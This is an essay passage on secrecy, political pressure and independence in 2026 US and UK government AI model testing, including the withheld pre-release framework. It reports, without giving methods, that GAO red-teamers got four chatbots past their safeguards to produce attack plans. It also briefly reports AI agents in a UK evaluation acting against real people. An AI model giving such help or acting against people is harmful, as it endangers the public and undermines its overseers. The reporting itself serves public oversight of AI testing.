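Until the middle of 2026, outsiders could compare some developers' claims with the government's findings, because CAISI published assessments of AI models. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing them while the government implemented that month's executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had CAISI remove its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders lost a way to check the advice developers received, though developers may have noticed little difference in it because CAISI continued to test models privately.

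In August, the White House said it had discussed the government's new testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not publish the details, according to a column in Semafor. The government wants developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration declined to produce the key records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the administration withheld all 60 pages covered by its letter of 30 October, including the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before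 its release.

Meanwhile, the testing centre's ties to the White House grew closer. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name followed an executive order that required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of science policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing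 its research.

Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, and none of it shows that anyone altered a test result. Critics told AP they feared the White House might change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

The new reporting lines combine roles that are safer apart. The government chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to Cairncross's office. If CAISSI's officials report to him, the people who find a model's weaknesses will answer to someone whose office also helps decide who may use the model early. A developer might then be less willing to show CAISSI an unfinished risk model, even though the framework is officially voluntary.

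### Does the secrecy protect anything?

Some of this information probably does need to stay secret. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could gravely damage national security and reveal confidential business information. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal that access. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would reasonably want to keep private.

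These reasons for secrecy are weaker for other parts of the framework, because attackers would gain little from learning who makes the final decision about a model, what legal authority the government relies on, or how a company can appeal. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes Protect Democracy's case that the public should know how the government decides which models to approve. He writes that the government is already choosing which companies may release products. The public evidence doesn't go that far, since the framework is voluntary on paper and no outsider has read it.

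Secrecy can also hide weak advice. The Semafor columnist doubts that the government is concealing a sophisticated method, because he thinks no such method exists yet. If he is right, publishing the framework would do little harm to security but might be embarrassing. Similarly, the secret US bioterrorism assessment of 2006 looked authoritative until outside reviewers found mistakes in its statistics.

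Evidence of capture by industry is mixed. The government discussed the framework with two of the companies it would apply to, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. But a testing scheme designed without the developers could easily require the wrong things. OpenAI also lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of capture, in which companies want a weak tester. A more cynical explanation is that developers preferred a civilian centre they knew to security agencies that might delay their releases. Without the records, outsiders can't tell which motive was stronger.

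### Depending on a hostile government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude raised the opposite worry, that a government might use its advice against a company. The government banned Anthropic's products, the Pentagon also treated the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Allen calls the government's actions retaliation.

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment, and some officials thought the dispute was the reason, according to the Hindustan Times. The removal gave people grounds to doubt CAISI's independence, and so did the appointment, because he had recently worked for a company whose models CAISI tests.

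Anthropic had relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for its nuclear tests, so it could not simply stop dealing with the government. The White House also discussed the testing framework with Anthropic and other companies that summer.

Political pressure makes some advice less reliable than other advice. In the utilities example, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that there are 60 groups, and its adviser says "too low" 80% of the time if there are 60 and 20% of the time if there are not. Suppose officials who want a quick release make the adviser suppress half of these warnings at random. Alternatively, suppose officials who dislike the company make the adviser issue a warning half the times it would otherwise have stayed quiet.

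| Pressure on the adviser | Probability of 60 groups after a warning | Probability of 60 groups after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 10% |
| To stay quiet | 63% | 22% |
| To raise alarms | 39% | 10% |

When an adviser is under pressure to stay quiet, their warnings are still meaningful, but their silence is less reassuring. Pressure to raise alarms makes their warnings less meaningful, without making their silence any less informative. A developer or outsider who knows which pressure the adviser faces can therefore tell whether to discount the warnings or the silence.

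In 2026 CAISI may have faced pressure both to withhold warnings and to issue them. White House advisers including David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of AI models, which would encourage silence about most companies. The quarrel with Anthropic could have encouraged warnings about that company. An outsider would therefore have more reason to be sceptical of a CAISI warning about a Claude model than of one about a competitor's.

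### The UK institute

Ministers could also put pressure on the UK AI Security Institute, since it is part of a government. AP puts CAISSI's allocation at $10M a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. A larger budget lets an institute hire its own specialists and depend less on what developers tell it about their models, but it does not protect the institute from pressure by the ministers who set that budget.

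The institute's publications are better evidence of independence. It continued to publish in 2026, and in August it reported that AI agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people. Publishing its own embarrassing mistake makes the institute more believable when it says that a developer's safeguards are strong. But in September the US government asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, which had no power to insist on access.

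### Publishing the question and the form of the answer

A developer could tell outsiders a good deal without revealing what an adviser said. For the utilities, it might publish: "We asked two government agencies about the number of attackers. Both compared our figure with their own and replied in one of four fixed categories. One objected to our figure, and we revised our risk model." Reporting how many advisers it asked and how many objected would stop the developer from publishing only the favourable reviews.

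Even publishing the question a developer asked and its estimates of harm before and after the consultation can reveal too much. A reader who sees the estimate double just after the consultation can guess the answer. Attackers may also learn from the question which target worries the developer. Publishing a year's consultations together, grouped by broad subject, would reduce both problems, but outsiders would learn less about each consultation.

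Governments can also describe records they withhold. When the White House refused to release records in October, it had to supply an index describing each one. The public learned from it the testing framework's title, date and length, and the legal grounds for keeping it secret. But it took a lawsuit to get the index, and readers have to trust the government's descriptions of its own documents.

### Marked redactions

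An adviser can also publish a report and mark what it has removed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, did something close to this in November 2026. In the spring, its investigators had secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They used a bomb plot scenario for two of the models and a power grid attack scenario for the other two. They got past each model's safeguards and obtained usable information within 12 hours.

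GAO withheld its prompts, its methods of evading the safeguards, and which model gave which answer. But it published the companies' objections, which may be the most useful part for an outsider. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the models, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). A reader can conclude that the safeguards could be beaten that spring, but not how often attackers would succeed.

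FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about GAO's tests, so they had no chance to prepare for them. GAO also answers to Congress, not the White House. The study isn't free of politics, since the senator who requested it wants new AI laws. Readers also have to take GAO's word that the terror plans the chatbots produced were largely viable.

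Redacted documents are of little use to outsiders when the part that matters is removed. The Cato Institute's *The FBI Built Secret AI “Election” Investigation Rules* (2026) describes an internal FBI paper on AI-generated political content. The FBI released its general statements about protecting free speech but blacked out the sentence listing what would justify reviewing such content. Because the gap is marked, Cato knows what to ask for. A less careful reader might be reassured by the visible parts and forget that the rule itself is missing. A developer that wrote "our adviser judged this estimate to be [removed]" would be honest but would tell readers almost nothing, so it should at least show whether the adviser agreed.

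### Reviewers with security clearances

Answering some questions about advice requires seeing what it is based on. An outside reviewer with a security clearance could read the agency's reasoning and publish a verdict without revealing the details. Such reviewers can reach an unwelcome conclusion and make it public, as a committee did in 2008 when it criticised the US bioterrorism assessment.

However, the government decides who gets a clearance and could favour reviewers it expects to be sympathetic. It can also object to what they want to publish. The public would have to trust the reviewer instead of the adviser, which is an improvement only if the reviewer has less to gain from the answer. A reviewer chosen by Congress or a scientific academy would be more convincing than one chosen by the agency or the developer.

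Companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will choose its own auditor. An auditor without a security clearance could check whether the company had recorded an agency's advice and acted on it, but not whether the advice was right.

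### Experts from several institutions and disciplines

A developer can also avoid relying on one adviser. xAI's list included CAISI, a government agency within NIST, as well as a biosecurity non-profit, a research institute and a consortium of biologists. White House pressure on NIST would not directly affect the other three. People from different disciplines also notice different mistakes.

Outsiders should still ask how separate the institutions are, since they may share a funder or staff as well as sources. For some secrets, no one outside government can give a second opinion. A panel of university physicists could not have checked whether NNSA had left anything important off the list of warning signs it gave Anthropic, because the law bars them from seeing the relevant facts too.
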